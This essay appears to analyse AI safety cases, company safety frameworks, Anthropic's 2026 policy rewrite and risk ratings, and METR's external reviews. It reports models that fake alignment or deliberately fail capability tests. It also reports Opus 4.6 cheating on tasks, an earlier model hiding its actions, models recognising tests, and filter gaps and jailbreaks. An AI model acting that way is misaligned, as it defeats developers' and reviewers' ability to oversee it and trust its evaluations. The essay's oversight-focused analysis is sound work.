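*Safety Cases*, published by Joshua Clymer and colleagues in March 2024, was one of the first detailed proposals for AI safety cases. It describes four kinds of argument a developer could make. The first is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. If it is able to, the developer could argue that control measures such as monitoring would prevent one or, if those aren't strong enough, that the model is trustworthy and wouldn't cause one. The fourth kind relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned credibility as advisers. The easier arguments stop working as models improve.

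*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, recommends using safety cases in both voluntary policies and regulation. One of their main advantages is flexibility, since a regulator can ask for a convincing argument without knowing which safeguards will work on a model that doesn't exist yet. Buhl and colleagues thought developers could already write rudimentary cases based on their frameworks, but that cases for future systems would probably need significant research breakthroughs. The ways a general-purpose model might fail are harder to list than the ways a pump might, because the model has open-ended uses and nobody fully understands how it works inside.

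Researchers have since written partial safety cases for specific threats, including hacking, models that scheme against their developers, and misuse. In a 2025 example about misuse, Clymer and different colleagues proposed measuring how much effort testers need to evade a model's safeguards, then using the result to estimate how many attackers would give up. The small case above is a much simpler version of that idea.

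Specialists from older industries think AI researchers could borrow more from them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British doctoral training centre for safe AI, reworks existing safety case sketches using methods from the field of safety assurance. Its case study combines deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, with the ability to help make weapons. This combination is particularly difficult because a deceptive model could deliberately fail tests of its ability to help with weapons, and testers would then learn very little from the results.

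Anthropic's recommendations for the industry use much the same logic. At each threshold, Anthropic wants developers to make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. It thinks the best way to implement this is for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether those arguments are adequate. The third parties would fill the regulator's role for oil platforms.

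### The Nimrod Review

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

In the Nimrod Review, published in October 2009, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that a competent one would have revealed the fire hazard and prevented the loss of the plane. Nearly everyone involved had assumed it was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork to confirm that. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was finished. Neither the ministry's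 project team nor QinetiQ caught this.

Haddon-Cave thought that safety cases in general were often too long, outsourced to people who didn't operate the equipment, and designed to argue that a system was safe instead of asking what might make it dangerous. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the similar criticism that people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

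The same thing could easily happen at an AI company with a release date. Its staff know which conclusion the company wants, they have probably used the model for weeks without trouble, and they can choose which tests to cite.

Supporters of safety cases have some good replies. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep the method and improve it. He proposed shorter documents called "risk cases", written by the people who run the equipment. Engineers including Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want authors to record the strongest objections to each claim and how they answered them. The Nimrod case did contain the warning signs, because a careful reader could have counted the open hazards. A reviewer could not have done that with a vague assurance that the plane was safe.

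These replies all depend on a reader who is willing to reject the document. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser who could have objected but didn't. Adding objections to the text wouldn't have helped much if nobody with authority had read them. AI developers can easily copy the format of a safety case, but they can't themselves supply a reader with the authority and willingness to reject it.

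### How much do safety frameworks commit companies to?

Frameworks are supposed to commit a company to future actions, but the most detailed study of them suggests that they do so only loosely. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

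Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The study also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best company on every criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

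The four ceilings average 54%, so the dimensions seem to count about equally. Governance has by far the largest gap, which is somewhat encouraging because appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which a safety case needs before it can begin.

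Vague wording lowered many scores. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say. Most also scored near zero on looking for risks they hadn't already thought of. They conclude that current frameworks may be more useful to companies internally than to outsiders trying to hold them accountable.

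The percentages reflect what companies wrote, so a company that runs a good internal audit but leaves it out of its framework gets no credit for it. The scoring involves judgement and measures whether a commitment is present more than whether it is any good. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who is also an author of the study, and people who prefer flexible policies would weight the criteria differently. The 54% score belongs to a hypothetical company, and nobody has shown that one firm could do everything on the list at once. The ranking is more credible than the exact numbers. The study predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so the 34% describes the old version.

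### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's old policy matched levels of model capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model reached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, the company was supposed to pause. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined.

The commitment always left Anthropic some discretion. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic could also edit the requirements. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3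 security had to stop. It argued that the relevant threats were more likely to come from a widely shared jailbreak than from stolen weights. That may well be right, but the timing shows how much control a company has over its own commitments.

The February version replaced the implied pause with risk reports, a public list of goals, and recommendations that Anthropic would follow fully only under certain conditions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, explained his reasons in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

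Karnofsky thinks people writing a risk report will find it easier to be candid because the report doesn't have to reach a particular conclusion. Under Anthropic's old rules, declaring that a model had reached one of the next thresholds could have forced the company to slow down or stop on its own. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expected the pressure to grow.

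Karnofsky also thought the higher levels were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and people understood the old policy to require defences against state-backed thieves by then. He saw no plausible way to build these defences in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Karnofsky wrote that staff facing goals like these could either bet on approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline never came.

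The argument about falling behind less careful rivals also applied. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" (quoted by Futurism). Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments to act. The unclear results on biological weapons made that unlikely, and Karnofsky expected that a company that paused alone would seem to be raising a false alarm.

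Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for help with biological weapons. He says the work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public requirement got them to cooperate. He is less sure that the policy improved security. It led staff to concentrate on protecting model weights, and he worries that they neglected more ordinary improvements.

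### What GovAI and the critics made of it

Williams and Freund, the GovAI researchers, saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause, but it believed it would lose its influence by doing so. It could keep the commitment and later use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

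They still had several objections. A pause would have signalled serious danger, and a report that finds the risk unacceptable but then justifies a release won't get the same reaction. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might weaken them without adding any reports. If only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it was in March. Anthropic could also have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing very capable models.

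Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on thezvi is much harsher. It argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on for important decisions, and that the policy no longer contains any gate that a model must pass before release. Anthropic promises to make a strong argument, but it also decides whether the argument is strong. In his view, a company that wants to proceed can always write a safety case that convinces itself. Haddon-Cave made the same complaint about the Nimrod safety case, though Anthropic hasn't written its safety case yet.

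Mowshowitz also found a gap in the commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety argument, and that if its rivals all have strong safeguards, it will match them. He thinks the most likely situation is a close rival with worse safeguards, which the policy doesn't cover. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and it now writes in the policy that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Neither statement requires it to pause.

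If a company can't be trusted to measure its models fairly when the result might force a pause, that is as good a reason to have someone else do the measuring as it is to remove the penalty. Mowshowitz repeats another critic's conclusion that Anthropic's worry about its own objectivity amounts to admitting that self-governance has failed, though he thinks it failed gracefully. Anthropic partly agrees, since it says that third parties should ideally judge these arguments, but it removed the penalty before any such arrangement existed.

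### Can reporting stand in for a commitment?

Reporting can affect decisions inside the company. Karnofsky describes colleagues who wanted to change a safeguard and realised that they would have to explain the change in the next update of a published report. Public goals seem to help as well. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match or beat all the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the target and judged the result, but it had stated only moderate confidence that it would succeed, so the goal wasn't trivial.

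The evidence from the contractor traffic is more mixed. The August report covers the period to 15 July 2026, so the eleven months without biological weapons filters must have begun by mid-August 2025, when the old policy was still in force. The pause commitment didn't prevent the lapse. The new reporting rules didn't end it quickly, but they led Anthropic to disclose it, and outsiders would probably not have learned about it otherwise.

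There is a little evidence for Karnofsky's claim about candour too. In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", even though it thought the lower rating was probably still defensible. That was an easy test, because neither rating would have harmed the company much. The rewrite removed one reason to avoid a "high" rating, but such a rating would still alarm customers, regulators and, since Anthropic listed its shares in November, investors.

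A risk report can't stop a release, which is the function critics cared about most. Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Nine months later Anthropic did slow down, though no threshold forced it to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported on 30 November that the company had paused general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the training delay proactive, not a response to a particular danger.

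A company without a pause commitment can still pause, as OpenAI did in August. But outsiders could not predict or insist on either decision, and they can't tell what would make the companies start again too early. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, a condition that depends entirely on Anthropic's own beliefs.

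A stronger arrangement would set in advance a risk rating at which the company stops, which Anthropic's policy doesn't do. But a stopping point would bring back the pressure Karnofsky described, because staff would again have a reason to rate the risk just below it. The obvious solution is for someone outside the company to assign the rating, or at least be able to reject it.

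## What do the published ratings reveal about uncertainty?

A risk rating can serve as a stopping point only if people agree on what it means. Anthropic has called its risks "very low but not negligible", "low", and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", and has not tied any of these phrases to a probability. When Anthropic announced its new policy in February 2026, it said Risk Reports would "quantify risk", but the ratings at the top of the reports use words rather than numbers.

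In August, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, while Mowshowitz, on thezvi, leaned towards "medium". He also pointed out that nobody has a strict definition of these words. People can therefore read the same evidence, choose different ratings and have no way to settle who is right.

### What probability could "very low" mean?

Suppose "very low" means a chance below 1% a year. Both 0.9% and 0.0001% qualify. If the event would kill a million people, the expected deaths each year are

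$$0.009 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 9{,}000 \qquad 0.000001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1$$

Adding "not negligible" rules out the bottom of the range, but readers can't tell how much it excludes unless they know where negligible ends. Even the 1% is a guess, since the lowest term British intelligence analysts use, "remote chance", goes up to 5%, while the lowest band in the UK's National Risk Register stops at 0.2%.

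A probability also needs a time period. A 1% risk in each three-month reporting period adds up to about 4% over a year. Anthropic doesn't state a period for its ratings, so it isn't clear whether "low" in August describes the next few months or the whole time the models will be in use.

Small risks also add up across companies. If five developers each carry an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

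$$1-0.99^{5} \approx 4.9\% \text{ in one year} \qquad 1-0.99^{50} \approx 39\% \text{ in ten years}$$

All five developers could honestly call their own risk very low. They could also do so if each had a yearly risk of 0.0001%, which would make their combined risk over ten years about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

The 39% figure depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If all five companies would fail together, for example because one jailbreak works on every model, the chance of a failure stays at 1% a year and reaches about 10% over ten years. Failures can also be correlated across years. Part of the 1% may reflect uncertainty about a fixed fact, such as whether current training methods produce models that hide their goals. A few years without a failure would then be some evidence that they don't, and the total risk would grow more slowly.

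In February, Anthropic wrote that each of its ratings held for both marginal risk and absolute risk, which is the total risk if every developer behaved as it does. In the example above, the marginal risk is about 1% and the absolute risk about 4.9%. A verbal rating that fits both must either cover a wide range or refer to risks so small that a factor of five hardly matters.

The ratings also leave out an indirect effect. Anthropic acknowledged in the same report that its work may speed up other developers, for instance by showing that AI is profitable, and that those developers may have weaker safeguards. It called this a meaningful caveat to its low-risk conclusions and said it was hard to quantify.

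### How readers interpret the words

Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the CIA's intelligence estimates, showed in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, that people can agree on a phrase without noticing that they mean different odds by it. In 1951 his office had warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When an official asked what that meant, Kent said he had odds of about 65 to 35 in mind. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

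The best-known experiments use probability terms from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Unlike Anthropic, the IPCC defines its terms. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, and "very unlikely" means below 10%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability the writers meant. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical range printed beside the word in the sentence.

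Volunteers in the first group gave answers much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and the table of definitions didn't fix this. Printing the numerical range in the sentence brought people's answers noticeably closer to the official meaning and helped them separate the terms more clearly. Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern.

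In three experiments, Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) found that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it described a worse outcome.

Nobody seems to have run these experiments on AI risk reports, but the results suggest that vague wording could hurt Anthropic as well as its readers. If the company privately means one in 100,000 by "very low", members of the public may well take it to mean several in a hundred, especially since the subject is mass death. Specialists used to reading safety documents might take it to mean something far smaller. The IPCC's experience also suggests that a glossary at the back of the report wouldn't help much, and that the numbers would have to be next to the rating.

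### What a risk matrix can't rank

Putting the words in a risk matrix doesn't solve the problem. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks, where risk is probability multiplied by severity. Most pairs get the same rating, or ratings whose ranges overlap.

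The order can also come out backwards. Take the invented matrix used earlier for stolen model weights, and suppose that "high impact" begins at $1 billion. A 6% chance of losing $1.1 billion gets a "high" rating. A 4% chance of losing $50 billion gets "medium", because 4% is in the lowest band of likelihood. The expected losses are

$$0.06 \times \$1.1\text{bn} = \$66\text{m} \qquad 0.04 \times \$50\text{bn} = \$2\text{bn}$$

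so the matrix ranks the smaller risk above one about thirty times as large. Cox showed that errors like this can make a matrix worse than choosing at random when the rarest events are also the most severe. That is roughly the situation with pandemics, nuclear accidents and the AI risks in these reports.

Cox proves that a consistent risk matrix can't give its top rating to anything in the lowest band of likelihood, however many people the event would kill. He requires only that every risk with the top rating be larger than every risk with the bottom rating. The lowest band extends down to zero, and a tiny enough probability multiplied by any fixed harm is tiny, so each cell in that band contains some risks with almost no expected loss. Cells with the bottom rating contain some risks with a larger expected loss than that. If any cell in the lowest band had the top rating, some "critical" risks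 would therefore be smaller than some "low" ones.

The companies that rate catastrophic AI risks mostly place them in that band. A board that sorts its matrix by colour will rank them below ordinary problems such as late projects and staff turnover, unless someone handles them separately.

Anthropic doesn't publish a risk matrix or score likelihood and impact separately, so each one-word rating has to combine the two. "Low" for novel weapons could describe a small chance of an enormous harm, while "low" for sabotage describes a chance of making some later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic said in a February footnote that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage, the quantity Cox would want, and at other times reasons informally. It did not publish the estimates.

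### How the ratings moved in 2026

By August all four of Anthropic's ratings were some version of "low".

| Threat | February | August | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (called sabotage in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low | Cybersecurity incidents made Anthropic less certain |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence | Task-based tests saturated |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible | A safeguard had not run on some traffic, and Anthropic corrected the February rating to low |
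| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty | The rating stayed the same, but the threshold and the evidence changed |

The assessed misalignment risk had been rising for longer than the table shows. Bowman and colleagues rated it "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low", but higher than for earlier models. It had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions of Mythos Preview had in rare cases hidden what they were doing. In August 2026, after the July incidents, the company moved to the next higher rating.

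The Next Web reported that senior people inside Anthropic argued both for and against the August change. The disagreement came out in Claude's review of the report, but the final rating does not show it. A range such as "our staff's estimates run from 0.01% to 1%" would have shown it in one line.

Going by Anthropic's formal ratings, automated-research risk rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, which makes three increases out of four. Press accounts differ on this. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating "stays at" low and only two of the four went up. The confusion probably began with Anthropic's wording in February. Anthropic wrote "very low" in the summary table and the formal assessment, but called the risk "low" when discussing what the model could do, and referred to its "case for low risk" a few pages later. METR also used "very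 low" when it reviewed that section in May and found the conclusion inadequately supported.

The most unusual change is the corrected rating for known biological weapons, which Anthropic raised from February's "very low" to "low". The February rating relied partly on filters that turned out to be off for contractors. Staff reviewed the conversations that an automated search had flagged, found no clearly concerning misuse, and concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. But Anthropic was still worried about "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", as quoted by The Next Web.

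That is a sensible reason to raise a rating. People at Anthropic had believed that their safeguards worked as described, and they learned from the discovery that one of their descriptions could be wrong for nearly a year without anybody noticing.

The unchanged rating may deserve the most attention. In February Anthropic judged that its models could not "significantly help" well-resourced groups make novel weapons. By August it thought they might, but it had rewritten the threshold and judged that they did not meet the new one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the same rating as before, low with substantial uncertainty. The new threshold may be justified, but someone comparing only the two summary ratings would miss a considerable change in Anthropic's view of what its models can do.

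### When the tests run out

A test saturates when models score so well that it can no longer measure improvement. Saturation matters for automated research because Anthropic's low rating depends on showing that its models can't yet do the work.

Most of February's evidence was already near this point. Anthropic listed five pieces:

- Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 hard software engineering problems on average.
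- It reached or nearly reached the ceiling on most tasks in one set of AI research tests.
- On another set it scored 0.613. A score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher.
- None of 16 technical staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.
- Progress across models looked roughly steady, though Anthropic had low confidence in this.

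A model that scores below 0.6 is almost certainly not good enough, but one that scores above it may or may not be. The threshold is rough because the test designer chose it by judgement. Once Opus 4.6 had passed it, the test result no longer supported the low rating, which then relied more on the staff survey.

Sixteen people is a small sample. If Anthropic had picked them at random, a result of none out of 16 would still be quite compatible with about one in six of its technical staff thinking the model could do the job:

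$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^{16} \approx 5\%$$

The staff's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 boosted their productivity also varied widely, from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. By August, according to Mowshowitz's commentary on thezvi, a substantial number of engineers thought models might fully replace junior employees within several months.

When its tests became saturated, Anthropic built harder ones, including the one on which Model 2 scored 62.8%, and looked for signs that AI development as a whole was speeding up. In August it concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet reached the threshold of doubling its speed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) noted that the company was less confident in this judgement than before. A speed-up is harder to measure than a test score because nobody can observe how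 fast the research would have gone without AI.

It is also unclear how much danger lies beyond the threshold. Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning. In the scenario it fears most, AI improves AI and the gains compound, with an effect equivalent to multiplying computing power by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. The top of that range is ten million times the bottom, and the harm at either end is unknown.

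### Where the uncertainty comes from

"Substantial uncertainty" might refer to doubt about what a model can do, whether its safeguards work, or whether a test measures the right thing. More testing helps with doubts about the model, and an audit helps with doubts about the safeguards. A flawed test needs replacing, because repeating it would make the result more precise without making it correct.

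Anthropic explains uncertainty best when it discusses its tests. In February it gave three reasons why its biological test results were hard to translate into real danger. It didn't know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagreed about how much hands-on experience matters, and it had to test harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. It also published enough detail for readers to see how wide the margins were.

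In one trial, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those with a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, give or take 13 points. That is 2.53 times the internet group's score, just under Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times. But a score at the threshold would be 70%, well within the margin of error, so the trial couldn't establish whether the model was above or below it. Every participant also made critical mistakes, which suggests lower risk. Anthropic had already applied its stronger protections to Opus 4, and did not repeat the trial for the more capable Opus 4.6.

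On the models themselves, the main text is more informative than the ratings. In February, Anthropic graded the strength of its reasons for reassurance about each of the eight routes to sabotage. Its confidence that the model wouldn't want to cause harm was strong for three routes and moderate for five, while monitoring was moderate for five and weak for three. Protection was thinnest against a model secretly running inside the company for a long time, where Anthropic had only one moderate reason and one weak one. That route is the best place to look for an error in the "very low" rating.

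Safeguards were the weak point in February. Anthropic admitted some doubts, including that it had not tested its automatic monitors end to end. It also wrote that it expected its biological filters to be down only rarely, but the gap in the contractor traffic had by then been open for about nine months. Anthropic had considered several ways attackers might get past a working filter, but its report did not address the contractors' platforms.

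Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why this kind of oversight matters so much for rare disasters. When experts calculate a tiny probability, the figure holds only if their argument is sound. The full probability of a catastrophe $C$, given an argument that may be sound ($A$) or flawed, is

$$P(C) = P(C \mid A)\,P(A) + P(C \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

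Suppose Anthropic's argument implies a risk of 0.01% a year if it is sound. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that it is flawed, and that the risk would then be 2%. The total is

$$0.95 \times 0.01\% + 0.05 \times 2\% \approx 0.11\%$$

This total is eleven times the argument's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. If a surprising incident raises that chance from 5% to 10%, the total nearly doubles to 0.21%, even though the argument has not changed.

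August's misalignment rating is a real example of this. Anthropic raised it because of doubt, though it still thought its arguments supported "very low". If the rating describes the total risk, it should include the extra doubt, and "low" was correct. If it describes the risk assuming that the arguments are sound, "very low" could still have been correct. Anthropic hasn't explained which it means. The phrase "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" is ambiguous in the same way, since readers can't tell whether "low" already includes the uncertainty.

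Other companies express doubt mainly through what they do. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer for the user, and treated it as "High" capability for biological and chemical risks. OpenAI defines that level as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model could do this, but was turning on the safeguards for that level as a precaution. Google DeepMind leaves a margin by setting an "alert threshold" below each of its capability thresholds. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the capability threshold.

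Both approaches give readers something they can check, because a safeguard is either on or off. Both also show which way the company leans when the evidence is ambiguous. Neither includes an estimate of the danger that remains once the safeguards are on, so doubts about the safeguards themselves are easy to miss. Anthropic attempts that estimate, which exposes it to criticism that the others mostly avoid.

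### Should developers publish probabilities?

Anthropic has begun to, in a small way. In February Anthropic wrote only that a catastrophe involving a novel weapon needed several unlikely steps and was therefore highly unlikely. In August it gave numbers for each step, which Mowshowitz summarised on thezvi. Each group capable of such a project has a 1% to 10% chance of attempting it, each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. For a single group, that makes

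$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = \tfrac{1}{200{,}000} \qquad 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = \tfrac{1}{500}$$

Anthropic's overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Each end is ten times the corresponding figure for one group, so the company seems to have assumed about ten groups.

The top of the range is 400 times the bottom. Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19, which would mean something like 100 million deaths. The expected toll is then about 500 deaths a year at the bottom of the range and 200,000 at the top. These rough figures cover the whole danger, not just the part AI adds. Both fit the description "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", and a reader could not have worked out either figure from those words alone.

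Critics can also use numerical ratings to calculate how much an objection would change the result, which they could not do with "highly unlikely". Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's estimate of the chance of an attempt is too low, and that Anthropic treats the top of its range as a ceiling when the real uncertainty extends further. On the first point, Anthropic cited credible evidence in February that secret weapons programmes exist. If one of the ten groups is certainly trying, the bottom of the range rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 1,800, and the top from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 26.

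Asking for numbers can also expose disagreements that verbal ratings would miss. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how often they expected to lose a shuttle. Working engineers said around 1 in 100 flights, and managers said around 1 in 100,000. Both groups might have agreed that the risk was "very low". Over the programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

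The shuttle also shows how numbers can mislead. The managers' precise, official figure was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand, and it probably made the shuttle sound safer than any adjective would have. AI catastrophes have no comparable track record, so a bad estimate could go uncorrected for a long time. Staff may not even agree on a number to publish. Anthropic wrote in February that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood for the automated-research threat. Averaging guesses that differ by a factor of a thousand gives a figure that few of the people who made them believe, and headlines would leave out the caveats.

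Companies also have self-interested reasons to avoid numbers. A company that published a 0.5% annual chance of contributing to a million deaths would be announcing 5,000 expected deaths a year, and its lawyers, customers and shareholders would object. A rating of "low" provokes less objection. This very likely plays some part, though Anthropic hasn't given it as a reason.

The case for numbers looks stronger, provided they are ranges and appear beside the words. A rating such as "very low (between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year)" isn't falsely precise, and it would let readers compare companies, add up their risks and notice when a rating drifts. Where staff disagree, the company could publish the spread of their estimates.

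The most useful numbers may be forecasts of smaller events that happen often enough to check. In 2025, for example, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks that unlock the whole range of biological questions would be available on no more than 10 to 20 percent of days. In February it reported that it knew of no such days in more than six months, though it admitted that jailbreaks found privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. A similar forecast about how much of its traffic the filters covered would have required someone to measure that coverage, and the contractor gap might not have lasted eleven months.

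## Can outsiders check what a developer reports?

Most of the evidence behind a risk rating stays inside the company. Anthropic's February report, for example, did not mention that the company's biological filters were off for contractors. An outside reviewer can see more, but only with the company's permission. The nonprofit METR has had that permission most often, mainly at Anthropic, and its reviews are the best evidence of what outside checking can do.

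### The pilot review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's first attempt at a risk report, which covered whether Claude Opus 4 might work against its developer. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft, an internal team's critique of it, samples from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that the model was below an autonomy threshold.

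METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions the argument needed, for the company to confirm or deny. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. Anthropic relies partly on this text to spot bad intentions, so it matters whether training has taught the model to keep them out of it. Anthropic first answered that training had put only negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nothing suggests that anyone had lied. A company can be wrong about how it trained its own model, and in this case a follow-up question led it to find the mistake.

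METR had less success verifying the answers. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the completed checklist, to see whether their accounts matched it. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also couldn't check Anthropic's estimates of the effective computing power behind Opus 4. A process like this is much better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate deception.

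METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might hide bad aims by something like instinct, without writing them down, and that Anthropic's tests might miss them. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three and nine, largely because Anthropic had fixed problems in the meantime. The risk report improved, but the published review gives a milder impression of how many faults METR had found.

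### The review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic sent METR its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, including the five passages missing from the public version, and it answered more than two dozen questions about the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March, agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But the reviewers said they were "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

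One reason was that models can often recognise a test, and Anthropic had not looked closely enough at how this affected its results. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment hadn't caught. While measuring how long a task the model could handle, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it didn't check the two models in the same way. It recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all activity in Claude Code, its coding agent, rather than the 10% it monitored at the time.

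In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR that a published test of the model's ability to carry out a secret side task had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments.

METR added that it was confident partly because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Its next review relied much more heavily on that kind of evidence.

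### The right conclusion on weak evidence

In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, the reviewers again agreed with the rating of "very low" for the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, but they thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish it.

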